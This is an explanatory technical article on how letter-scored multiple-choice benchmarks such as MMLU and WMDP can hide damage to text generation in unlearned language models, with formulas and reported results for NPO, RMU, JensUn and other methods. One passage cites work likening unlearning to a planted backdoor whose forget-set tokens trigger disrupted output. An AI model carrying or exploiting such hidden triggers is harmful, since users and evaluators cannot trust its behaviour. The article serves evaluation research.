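# Why multiple-choice scores miss damage to text generation in unlearned language models

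## Unlearning, retain sets and how multiple-choice questions are scored

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour while keeping its other abilities. It began as a response to privacy law and has since spread to large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) list three kinds of material that a developer may want to remove from such a model: private details about individuals, copyrighted text, and knowledge that could help someone do serious harm.

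The exact way to remove unwanted data from a model is to retrain it from scratch on everything else. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for unlearning methods, treats the retrained model as the ideal, in that an unlearned model should behave as if it had never seen the removed text. Retraining for every removal request is far too expensive, so researchers instead spend a comparatively short time adjusting the weights of the finished model, called the *original model*.

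They need two bodies of data for this. The *forget set* holds the data whose influence should go, and the *retain set* stands for everything on which the model should behave as before. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the task as a single minimisation over the model's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

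Here $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model moves away from what it learned from $D_f$. The retain loss $\ell_r$ rises as the model gets worse on $D_r$ or drifts from its old behaviour there. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much forgetting the researcher will give up to protect the rest of what the model learned. When $\lambda = 0$, the objective does nothing to protect it.

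The common unlearning methods differ mainly in the forget loss. GradDiff (gradient difference) trains the model to increase its prediction error on the forget set and reduce it on the retain set. NPO (negative preference optimisation) treats each forget-set passage as a rejected answer and lowers its probability relative to the original model's. Its updates weaken as that probability drops, whereas those of plain gradient ascent do not, and Fan and colleagues note that gradient ascent often ends in collapse. SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the passage.

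RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) instead changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. It trains the model so that activations at one layer move toward a fixed random vector on forget-set text and stay close to the original model's on retain-set text. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) trained RMU on models of seven and eight billion parameters in only about twenty minutes on one graphics processor.

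### MMLU and WMDP

After unlearning, researchers have to show that the model's other abilities survived, and they usually do so with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an exam with four options per question. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had students collect the questions from free online sources such as practice papers for medical licensing. The exam has 14,079 test questions across 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Random guessing scores 25% on average. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score roughly 90%.

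Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions for MMLU so that a program could mark the answers. Some researchers at the time wanted evaluation to move to text that models generate, but Hendrycks and colleagues considered such text notoriously hard to evaluate, with no standard metric. MMLU therefore left out writing ability by design. That was sensible for comparing models that could all more or less write, but an unlearning procedure may itself have damaged the model's writing.

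MMLU became a standard part of unlearning research through a second benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions are a proxy because experts wrote them about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, so that the test could be made public without revealing the dangerous knowledge itself. The same paper introduced RMU, and its results on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, set the pattern for later work. Accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

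The target for WMDP accuracy is 25%, since a model with no knowledge of a topic should score about the same as guessing among four options. A score far below 25% would be suspicious if the scoring always returns one of the four letters, because consistently avoiding the right answer also takes knowledge. The standard report of success therefore became WMDP accuracy close to 25% with MMLU accuracy unchanged, and it remains in use. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses accuracy on WMDP and MMLU questions as its WMDP metric, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber accuracy along with average MMLU accuracy, its measure of preserved utility.

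"Retain set" can mean the texts used to protect a model during unlearning or, more recently, the questions used to check afterwards whether that protection worked. *Distinguishable Deletion* uses the second meaning when it calls MMLU the "retained dataset" of WMDP. Li and colleagues did not train on MMLU questions. They first assembled biology and computing texts for the retain loss, but switched to Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after finding that RMU worked better when the retain text looked nothing like the forget text.

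Besides MMLU, Li and colleagues ran MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation and instruction-following, on which Zephyr-7B's score fell only from 7.33 to 7.10 after RMU. A rival method, SCRUB, kept 51.2% on MMLU but fell to 1.43 on MT-Bench, an early hint that the two measures can diverge. Fan and colleagues tabulate how the original papers tested twelve unlearning methods. The table lists WMDP results for seven of them, and all seven papers measured forgetting on WMDP by multiple choice only. Four of the seven, including the SimNPO paper, also measured retained ability in that setting by multiple choice only.

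The MMLU score also helps determine which model gets reported. Unlearning runs are erratic and have several settings to tune, so researchers train many versions and choose among them. Doshi and Stickland looked for versions that scored less than 20% on the forget questions, more than 50% on MMLU and more than 5 on MT-Bench. If a team selects on MMLU alone, it can't distinguish a version with intact MMLU accuracy but ruined prose from one that still writes well.

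Some unlearning evaluations don't rely on multiple choice. MUSE measures retained ability by having the model write answers to questions about the retain set and computing their word overlap with reference answers. But MUSE covers news articles and the Harry Potter books, and evaluations of hazardous-knowledge removal mostly use multiple choice.

### One question, three scoring procedures

A phrase like "57.1% on MMLU" leaves open how anyone determined what the model answered. A language model doesn't tick boxes. It takes a text and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, and the evaluator has to turn those probabilities into a choice. Take this made-up question, set out in the style of the original MMLU prompt:

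```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

Why does the Moon show phases?
A. The Earth's shadow falls on it
B. The Sun lights half of it, and the share of that half we can see changes
C. Clouds cover part of it
D. It changes shape
Answer:
```

Evaluators often put up to five solved questions on the same subject in front, so that the model has the format before it.

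*Letter scoring* is the procedure that Hendrycks and colleagues used. The evaluator feeds in the prompt once and looks only at the last position, directly after "Answer:". There the model has a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The evaluator picks out four of them and takes the largest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{k \in \{A, B, C, D\}} z_k(x)$$

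where $x$ is the prompt and $z_k(x)$ the logit of letter $k$. If the model gives the four letters probabilities of 0.08, 0.71, 0.03 and 0.02, the answer is B and the model earns the point. The remaining 0.16 lies on other tokens and plays no part. Because only the order of the four letters counts, the procedure is blind to how likely the model is to write any of them. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post from the company that ran a public ranking of open models, illustrates this with a model whose most probable next token is the word "Zygote". It would have written "Zygote", and it still gets the point, because the correct letter came out ahead of the other three.

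*Whole-answer scoring* compares the probabilities of the full options. The evaluator appends each option to the prompt in turn, reads off the probability of every token in it given the tokens before it, and adds up the logarithms. Long options have more terms to add, and each term is negative or zero, so the plain sum favours short answers. Length normalisation divides by the number of tokens:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{k} \; \frac{1}{T_k} \sum_{t=1}^{T_k} \log p(a_{k,t} \mid x, a_{k,1}, \dots, a_{k,t-1})$$

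where $a_{k,t}$ is the $t$-th token of option $k$ and $T_k$ its length. Suppose option A has 6 tokens and a total log-probability of −9, and option B has 18 tokens and a total of −18. On the raw totals A wins. Per token, A stands at −1.5 and B at −1.0, so B wins, and the model has the question right. Whole-answer scoring looks at far more of the model's behaviour than a single position does, but the model still writes nothing. At every step it predicts the next token of a sentence that a human composed, an arrangement known as *teacher forcing*.

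In the third procedure, the model writes its own reply and the evaluator extracts an answer from it. The reply to the Moon question might be "B", "The answer is B", a correct explanation that never mentions a letter, or nonsense, so the evaluator needs rules for which of these count. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a strict version in which the model has to generate the letter as text. Even this tests very little writing, because a model that would repeat one syllable forever after producing "B" still passes.

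The choice among these procedures can move a score a long way. Hugging Face ran the same models on the same questions under all three, after readers noticed that the leaderboard's MMLU figure for Meta's LLaMA model was much lower than the published one. Some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Letter scoring | Whole-answer scoring | Generated letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 48.8 | 63.7 |
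| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 45.7 | 58.3 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 52.7 | 57.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 34.2 | 33.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |

LLaMA-65B loses almost 15 points when the evaluator switches from scoring letters to scoring whole answers, and Falcon-7B gains nearly 10. LLaMA-30B beats Falcon-40B under letter scoring but loses to it under whole-answer scoring. Letter scoring agrees closely with scoring the letter the model generates, and the two never differ by more than 2.4 points across the eight models Hugging Face tested. That agreement is probably part of why letter scoring seems like a fair substitute for asking the model a question. Letter scoring also needs only one pass through the network per question and no extraction rules. But all eight were ordinary pretrained models, tested with solved examples in the prompt, so these results don't show whether the two scores would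 agree after unlearning.

Unlearning papers that test on WMDP commonly use letter scoring. Li and colleagues give the model a prompt without solved examples and take the top logit among A, B, C and D as its answer. They use a public software package, the LM Evaluation Harness, to standardise the prompts, and follow the same set-up for MMLU. The harness once scored MMLU by whole answers, but its maintainers later changed it to match the original letter method, so a team that runs its standard MMLU task today gets letter scoring by default.

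Doshi and Stickland tested the same RMU version of Zephyr-7B, which Li and colleagues had provided, but their scoring allowed for the model giving no answer. They reported accuracy both over all questions and over only the answered ones. On the WMDP biology questions, the model got 14.6% right overall and 39.1% of those it answered, which means it answered only about 37% of them. By the same calculation, the original Zephyr-7B answered more than 99%. Li and colleagues had reported 31.2% for the unlearned model. The prompts differed slightly, since Doshi and Stickland left out the name of the subject, but most of the gap between 31.2% and 14.6% probably comes from questions where letter scoring records a choice but the model doesn't make one in its own reply.

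A developer may want an unlearned model to give no answer to questions about bioweapons, but letter scoring would also hide a failure to answer MMLU questions about astronomy or contract law. It picks one of four letters for every question, whether or not the model could write a sentence about the subject. An unchanged MMLU score means that the correct letter still outranks the other three about as often as it did before unlearning. People use these models to write text, and the score doesn't show whether the models can still do that.

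## Why the score can survive when generation fails

When a language model writes, it chooses each token from its whole vocabulary, and that token becomes part of the input for the next one. Letter scoring compares only four tokens, the answer letters. Damage can therefore ruin the text without changing the score, as long as the four letters stay ranked in the same order.

### Four logits and the rest of the vocabulary

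A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. For a vocabulary $V$ it gives token $k$ the probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \frac{p_B}{p_C} = e^{z_B - z_C}$$

Dividing one letter's probability by another's cancels the softmax denominator, so the ratio depends only on the two letters' logits. Adding the same constant to all four letter logits doesn't change these ratios, so it doesn't affect letter scoring. Raising another token's logit doesn't affect it either, because the larger denominator shrinks all four letter probabilities by the same factor.

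Here is an invented example, using the question about the phases of the Moon. The original model gives the four letters 0.02, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.01, and 0.02 to everything else. Suppose that unlearning raises the logit of one junk token until it stands about seven units above that of B, and alters nothing else:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.00090 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
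| D | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Four letters together | 0.98 | 0.00098 |
| Junk token | about 0 | 0.999 |
| All other tokens | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| Answer under letter scoring | B | B |
| First token the model writes | B | junk |

B is still eighteen times as probable as C, so the model still scores the point by the same margin. But under greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most probable token, it now outputs junk. If it instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it would produce one of the letters about once in a thousand tries.

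The row that gives the damage away is the total over the four letters, the *option probability mass*:

$$m(x) = \sum_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p_k(x)$$

The mass $m$, the total probability on the four answer letters, falls from 0.98 to 0.00098. When $m$ is above 0.8, letter scoring always picks the letter that greedy decoding would print. The leading letter holds at least a quarter of the mass, so its probability is above 0.2, while all the other tokens together have less than 0.2. Below 0.8, a token that isn't an answer letter can be more likely than the leading letter. Hugging Face probably found the two procedures so close on ordinary pretrained models because the solved examples in the prompt would have moved most of the probability onto the letters.

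A low option probability mass doesn't prove that a model is broken, though. A healthy chat model may begin its reply with "The answer is B", in which case most of the probability right after the question belongs to "The". *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) defends scoring at the first position on the grounds that the relative probabilities of the letters there stay meaningful even when the model would have opened with filler. It also adds up equivalent tokens such as "a" and "A", having found many cases where this changed the winning answer. But the defence assumes that the model is reasonably competent at following instructions, and an evaluator testing whether unlearning has damaged a model can't assume that. The option probability mass is informative mainly in comparison with the original model's on the same prompts, and it helps to look at which tokens gained the probability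 that the letters lost.

Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, made this comparison. Their model was LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked reply and fills in the tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They trained it to shrink its activations along 64 directions at each of three layers. One version used directions associated with cybersecurity text, and a control used random ones. They then put the same 100 WMDP cybersecurity questions to each model, scoring the letters and also letting the model write an answer:

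| | Original | Selected directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by letter scoring | 40 | 27 | 28 |
| Correct in the written answer | 26 | 3 | 7 |
| Empty written answers | 0 | 91 | 90 |
| Correct letter, empty answer | 0 | 24 | 21 |
| Median option probability mass | 97.97% | 0.22% | 0.43% |

Of the 27 questions that the first unlearned model got right by letter scoring, it gave an empty written answer to 24. The median mass fell by a factor of more than 400, close to the drop in the invented example.

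Unlearning doesn't explain all of the gap between the two kinds of accuracy, since the original model also did worse when it had to write its answers. The questions also came from the topic that Seo and Kim meant to remove, where a developer may not mind empty replies. They didn't measure the probability mass on MMLU, but there is some evidence that the failures spread beyond that topic. In a separate run with weaker suppression, a version that used randomly chosen directions lost only about one point on MMLU but returned nothing on 23 of 75 attempts at MMLU questions.

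Letter scores can change when damage shifts the four letter logits by different amounts. In the example, B leads C by 2.9 logit units, so C would overtake B only if it gained more than 2.9 units relative to B. A shift shared by all four logits doesn't affect the score. Finer measures can also fail to detect shared shifts. *RA$^2$* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method of that name, measures how far a model has drifted by comparing its four letter logits with the original model's, but subtracts the average of the four first. A model whose letter logits had all dropped by ten would therefore show no drift on this measure.

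A model computes each token's logit by multiplying the last activation by a vector specific to that token. Tokens with similar uses probably have similar vectors, so a disturbance to the last activation would shift the logits of A, B, C and D by similar amounts. This is a conjecture, but it fits what Seo and Kim measured on the random directions, where the letters lost nearly all their probability while accuracy on the full MMLU test fell only from 64.6% to 62.2%.

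Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) say in *Unlearning That Lasts* that taking the highest-scoring of the four options as the model's answer favours models that no longer write fluent replies. They therefore report MMLU mainly so that readers can compare their results with earlier papers, and they don't recommend it as a measure of what a model can still do.

### Clean text against the model's own text

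Letter scoring also looks at just one position, and everything before that position is text that a person wrote. In generation, the model has to continue from its own words. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y$ a reply written by a person. Under teacher forcing the evaluator reads off

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

for each token. When the model writes, it picks $\hat{y}_t$ from

$$p(\,\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{t-1})$$

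where the tokens with hats are ones that it produced earlier. If $\hat{y}_3$ is garbage, the garbage is part of the context for $\hat{y}_4$ and for everything after it. Under teacher forcing, a bad prediction at position 3 costs something at position 3 only, because the evaluator puts the correct token back before moving on.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that at every token a damaged model has a probability $\varepsilon$ of writing something that derails the reply for good. The share of replies still intact after $n$ tokens is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$:

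| Chance of derailing per token | 1 token | 20 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 98% | 82% | 37% |
| 1% | 99% | 82% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 95% | 36% | 0.004% | practically 0 |

If each token has a 1% risk of derailing the reply, 99 replies in 100 are intact after one token and about 13 in 100 after 200 tokens, which is a few paragraphs. Letter scoring corresponds at best to the one-token case, and it would record a letter even if the first token derailed the reply.

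The formula assumes that a derailed reply never recovers and that the risk at each token is the same whatever came before, but neither assumption is exactly true.

Models do recover from some mistakes. If a reply derails with probability $\varepsilon$ at each token and, once derailed, gets back on track with probability $r$ at each token, the share of derailed tokens in a long text settles at $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + r)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, that share is 9%, and a reader could still follow the messy reply. With $r = 0$, it is 100%. Models can usually recover from a wrong word but mostly not from repetition, because each repeated phrase makes another repetition more likely, so $r$ is close to 0 once a model falls into a loop. How badly errors accumulate therefore depends a lot on the type of damage.

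The risk also varies with the prompt. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) argues that a single token from the forget set, placed in an otherwise harmless question, can make an unlearned model misbehave. It compares unlearning to planting a backdoor, because training ties forget-set tokens to a disrupted internal state that they later trigger wherever they appear. If so, failures would cluster in certain prompts. Suppose that half of all prompts carry a 2% risk per token and half carry none. The average risk is still 1%, but 51% of replies survive 200 tokens instead of 13%. The formula's 13% is then too low for replies overall and far too high for the affected half, where fewer than 2% survive.

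The backdoor account suggests that the risk could instead rise over the course of a single reply. On a multiple-choice test, only words in the question and its options can act as triggers. A model that writes 200 tokens about, say, the history of medicine generates its own words, and any of them might be one that unlearning has tied to the disrupted state. A per-token fault too rare to affect a one-token test can still spoil most long answers, although the 13% is not a forecast for any particular model.

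### Scoring whole answers

Whole-answer scoring also picks the best of four, so it can miss the same uniform damage. In the earlier illustration of length normalisation, option A averaged −1.5 per token and option B, the correct answer, averaged −1.0. If damage lowers every token's log-probability by 3, A falls to −4.5 and B to −4.0, so B still scores higher, even though the typical probability of each of its tokens has dropped from 0.37 to 0.018. Without length normalisation, the same damage would lower the totals of long options more than those of short ones, so it can change the score, depending on the options' lengths. Both versions are teacher-forced, so errors never build up.

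The two ways of scoring can also disagree about whether an unlearned model has regained lost knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes both as reasonable ways to compute an answer and tests them on unlearned models that were trained further to restore the knowledge. Accuracy returned to the base model's level under letter scoring, but it did not recover as much when the researchers compared the average log-probability of the answer texts.

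An evaluator can learn more from the same calculation by recording the log-probabilities as well as the ranking. A drop from −1.0 to −4.0 per token on the correct answers is a clear sign of a problem. This check would catch a junk token that had become dominant after clean text, since it would take probability away from the correct token. It would not catch a model that predicts well after human text and fails only after its own, because the calculation never has the model continue its own text.

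### Forget losses that never stop pushing

The usual forget losses strongly change probabilities across the whole vocabulary and don't specify what the model should write instead. This can damage the model's text generation without changing how it ranks the answer letters, so the multiple-choice score can miss the damage.

Gradient ascent is the clearest example. It minimises the log-probability of the forget-set text, which has no lower bound. Cutting a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.000001 lowers the loss by 6.9, and another thousandfold cut lowers it by 6.9 again, even though the model would almost never have written the token before either cut. Singh and colleagues point out that nothing in such an objective preserves any of the original model, and they found gibberish in the output even when training included a retain loss to encourage readable text.

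Gradient ascent makes the damage worse by pushing harder on the logits as the model forgets. In ordinary training, the absolute values of the gradient on the logits at one position sum to $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token, so the push weakens as the model learns. Gradient ascent reverses the direction and keeps the size, so the push is weak while the model still knows the token (0.2 at $p = 0.9$) and close to its maximum of 2 once the token's probability is near zero. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) identifies both problems, gradients that vanish at the start of unlearning and gradients that explode later.

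*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) shows the runaway in practice. Its method combines a forget loss with a retain loss and other safeguards. Without the retain loss, the forget loss began to grow rapidly around the 100th training step and reached more than twenty times its starting size, and the model collapsed. Its language-modelling score dropped by 35 points, the largest drop from removing any single component. With all components in place, the score stayed high even after a thousand steps.

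NPO puts a brake on this. Differentiating its loss shows that it applies the gradient-ascent push multiplied by a weight,

$$w = \frac{2 r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}, \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the probability that the current model gives the forget-set passage, divided by the probability that the original model gave it, and $\beta$ is a setting that the researcher chooses. At the start $r = 1$ and $w = 1$, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. The weight halves when $r^\beta$ reaches one third. Since $r$ multiplies up over all the tokens in the passage, that point arrives quickly for long texts. With 100 tokens and $\beta = 0.1$, each token needs to become only about 10% less probable. With $\beta = 0.01$, each has to fall to a third of its old probability. Fan and colleagues searched over just this range of $\beta$, and within it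 the brake can come on early or very late. That fits the judgement of Singh and colleagues that NPO needs meticulous tuning. They also note that its loss, unlike that of gradient ascent, can't fall below zero, which in their experiments did prevent complete destruction of the model.

*RA$^2$* analyses a single small training step, treating the activations on nearby retain-set text as a flat patch in activation space. It shows that NPO moves the activation for a forget-set token in the same direction as gradient ascent, and that NPO's brake changes only the size of the move. In general, that direction leads away from the patch. RMU's random target has no particular connection to retained text either. In this analysis, a retain loss can protect clean retain-set examples, but it doesn't give the displaced activation a sensible target. The derivation covers only one step from an idealised starting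 point, and it supports the paper's own method, which pulls activations towards retained text. It still gives a reason to expect strange output after a forget-set token from gradient ascent, NPO and RMU.

### What NPO and RMU do to the logits

Fan and colleagues gave WMDP questions to three versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct: the original, one unlearned with NPO and one unlearned with RMU. For each version, they compared the logits of the four answer letters with those of the four tokens the model rated highest.

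After NPO, the logits of A, B, C and D had all fallen to similar low values, far below those of the top-ranked tokens, which belonged to malformed output. On one question about assembling the genomes of RNA viruses, the original model chose the correct option, B. Letter scoring compares only the four letters' logits, so it recorded the NPO model's answer as D, an ordinary wrong choice. When the NPO model had to write its answer, it repeated the fragment "@nate" over and over.

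After RMU, the logits stayed closer to the original model's, and the main change was in the order of the four letters. The RMU model also answered D on the virus question, but its written reply was "it is not the way it is added by someone", real words that don't answer the question. The two models therefore get the same multiple-choice result on this question, although the other model can no longer produce text in reply to it and the RMU model produces poor text.

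Fan and colleagues measured these logits on hazardous questions, which unlearning is supposed to affect. If NPO flattened the logits of the four answer letters in the same way on MMLU, accuracy there would fall towards 25% and the damage would show in the score. The score can survive if the letters stay in order on MMLU while junk tokens rise above them. Fan and colleagues' results suggest something like this, since a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, kept an MMLU accuracy of 0.72 after NPO while its score on school arithmetic problems that need a written solution dropped to zero. But they don't report the MMLU logits, so this mechanism is an inference from the two scores.

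RMU can damage generated text more than its logits for the answer letters suggest. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues analyse the case where RMU succeeds completely, so that every token of a forget-set text has an activation equal to one fixed random vector plus a small random error. To a first approximation, the next-token logits then follow a normal distribution with the same centre for every forget-set prompt, because the later layers receive nearly the same input each time. The prompt therefore has little effect on the logits, and which token has the highest logit depends largely on noise.

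Dang and colleagues checked this on Zephyr-7B with 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. The model wrote 30 tokens greedily for each question, and they recorded the highest logit at every step, a rough measure of how confident the model was in the token it wrote. In the RMU model these values clustered in a narrower band with a lower peak than in the original. This fits the RMU reply above, which wanders without making a definite statement. It also doesn't contradict Fan and colleagues, who studied a different model and looked at the position where it answers rather than at 30 tokens of generated text.

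Dang and colleagues' account applies only where RMU has moved the activations, which is on forget-set text and anything else that triggers the same response. Most MMLU questions contain neither, so the score barely changes. NPO and gradient ascent change output probabilities without being restricted to particular activations, which may be why their damage affects ordinary text more often.

### The first steps of training

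Another way to unlearn is to train the model towards a fixed refusal. This gives the model something definite to write, and the loss has a lower limit of zero. Training can still go wrong in the first few steps, and Singh and colleagues show how in a short proof.

Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea". The obvious loss for this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, taken here between the refusal and the model's prediction. JensUn uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence instead. It compares each of two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

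$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

Let $q$ be the probability that the model currently gives to the next token of the refusal. Their lemma states the total size of the gradient on the logits under each loss:

$$\text{KL: } \; 2(1-q) \qquad\qquad \text{JS: } \; q(1-q)\,\ln\frac{1+q}{q}$$

Before unlearning, the model has no reason to answer a factual question with "No idea", so $q$ is tiny. Some values worked out from the formulas:

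| Probability $q$ of the refusal token | Push under KL | Push under JS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.998 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.07 |

At $q = 0.001$ the KL loss pushes almost 290 times as hard as the JS loss. The retain loss in this set-up measures the distance from the original model, so its gradient is exactly zero at the first step, when the model has not yet changed. Training under KL therefore starts with a nearly maximal push to change and nothing opposing it. The retain loss starts to pull back only after the weights have moved. Under JS the forget push starts near zero, grows as the refusal becomes more likely, and never exceeds about 0.31, which gives the retain loss time to respond.

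Singh and colleagues tracked the quality of the model's replies during training and saw the pattern that the lemma suggests. Quality dropped sharply near the start with KL and did not recover, while it stayed almost level with JS. The two models' final MMLU scores hardly differed.

The lemma covers only the logits at one position, and the change in the weights also depends on other factors, including the learning rate and how the contributions of different positions add up. A small early gradient is also not always an advantage. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* treats vanishing gradients at the start as a fault and proposes a new loss partly to remove them. That paper studies losses that lower the probability of known text, whereas Singh and colleagues study a loss that raises the probability of an unlikely refusal, so the two findings may be compatible. Still,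 a small early gradient will slow training somewhat, and experiments are needed to show whether the benefit outweighs the delay.

### What the retain loss protects

The retain loss ought to prevent all this. For GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO in the experiments of Singh and colleagues, it is the standard language-modelling loss on retain-set text:

$$\ell_r = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_r} \; \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

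where $N$ is the number of examples in $D_r$. Every prediction in this sum comes after the correct earlier tokens. The loss is teacher-forced, in other words, just like whole-answer scoring. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* describes the main alternative, which penalises the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, and there too the data consist of a context from the retain set and the token that follows. JensUn replaces KL with JS and keeps the same contexts. RMU's retain loss compares activations instead of predictions, again on text that people wrote.

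The retain loss protects the model's next prediction after clean human text, and a multiple-choice score tests the same kind of prediction. Neither shows the model its own output, so a fault that appears only when the model continues its own output can grow during unlearning without raising the loss or lowering the score. This explanation is an inference, and none of these papers states it in this general form.

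The retain loss is, however, stricter than letter scoring in one respect. It covers the whole vocabulary, so a junk token that took over after retain-set text would raise the loss sharply. In the invented example, the correct letter became 1,000 times less probable, which would add 6.9 to the loss at that position. On text that resembles the retain set, then, the loss protects the option probability mass as well as the order of the letters. This protection weakens on other kinds of text. Li and colleagues, for instance, used Wikipedia articles to protect a chat model, and conversational replies don't look much like encyclopaedia entries.

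Averaging the loss over tokens further weakens the signal of damage. Suppose a junk token takes over at 1% of positions in the retain text, cutting the probability of the correct token a thousandfold each time. The average loss per token rises by $0.01 \times 6.9 \approx 0.07$. A healthy model might have an average loss of around two, so this is an increase of a few per cent, which could easily be mistaken for random variation between training runs. If each takeover permanently derailed a reply, the same 1% rate would ruin about 87% of 200-token replies.

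Seo and Kim make a narrower version of the argument about their own training objective, which overlaps even more closely with the test. One of their retain losses compares the unlearned model with the original on MMLU validation questions, after rescaling the probabilities of the four letters to add up to one. Because the rescaling removes the option probability mass from the loss, training could drive the mass towards zero without any penalty from that term. Seo and Kim suggest that this may have contributed to the fall from 97.97% to 0.22%. They propose two experiments to test the idea, measuring the mass on MMLU questions and adding a retain loss that preserves the mass itself.

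## Models with near-normal MMLU scores and failing text

Some unlearned models may score almost as well as the original on MMLU and still write badly. To find them, researchers have to measure both MMLU accuracy and writing quality in the same models. Singh and colleagues did this for most of the common unlearning methods when they compared them with their own method, JensUn.

### Near-identical MMLU scores, very different replies

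Singh and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model of about three billion parameters. The forget set contained 100 questions about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. For each method, they tuned the learning rate and retain weight and kept the settings that best balanced forgetting with retained ability.

MMLU accuracy was measured on 5,000 questions, with the highest-scoring option taken as the model's answer. The writing test used prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions. The variety score measures how varied the two- and three-word sequences in the replies are, and a low value usually means repetition. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a model judge prefers the unlearned model's reply to the original's, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means no change.

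| Method | Forget questions still answered (%) | MMLU (%) | Variety score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76 | 59.6 | 637 | 0.50 |
| DPO | 32 | 58.5 | 628 | 0.42 |
| KL to a refusal | 1 | 58.1 | 600 | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0 | 57.7 | 625 | 0.48 |
| SimNPO | 32 | 57.7 | 101 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 6 | 57.6 | 447 | 0.27 |
| GradDiff | 2 | 57.5 | 442 | 0.22 |
| RMU | 12 | 49.6 | 618 | 0.37 |
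| Gradient ascent | 0 | 23.4 | 0 | 0.00 |

DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model to prefer one reply to another, and here the preferred reply to a forget question is a refusal.

Six of the eight methods score between 57.5 and 58.5 on MMLU. A score on 5,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so these scores are almost no basis for ranking the six. Their win rates range from 0.10 to 0.48. SimNPO and JensUn have the same MMLU score, but the judge hardly ever preferred SimNPO's replies to the original model's, while JensUn's replies did about as well as the original's.

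The win rates come from 300 prompts, so their standard error is at most about 0.03. Singh and colleagues also report win rates for the same models on 100 prompts, where NPO scored 0.20 instead of 0.27, GradDiff scored 0.18 instead of 0.22, and the others differed by 0.01. Differences of a few hundredths therefore mean little, but the gap between SimNPO and JensUn is far too large to be noise.

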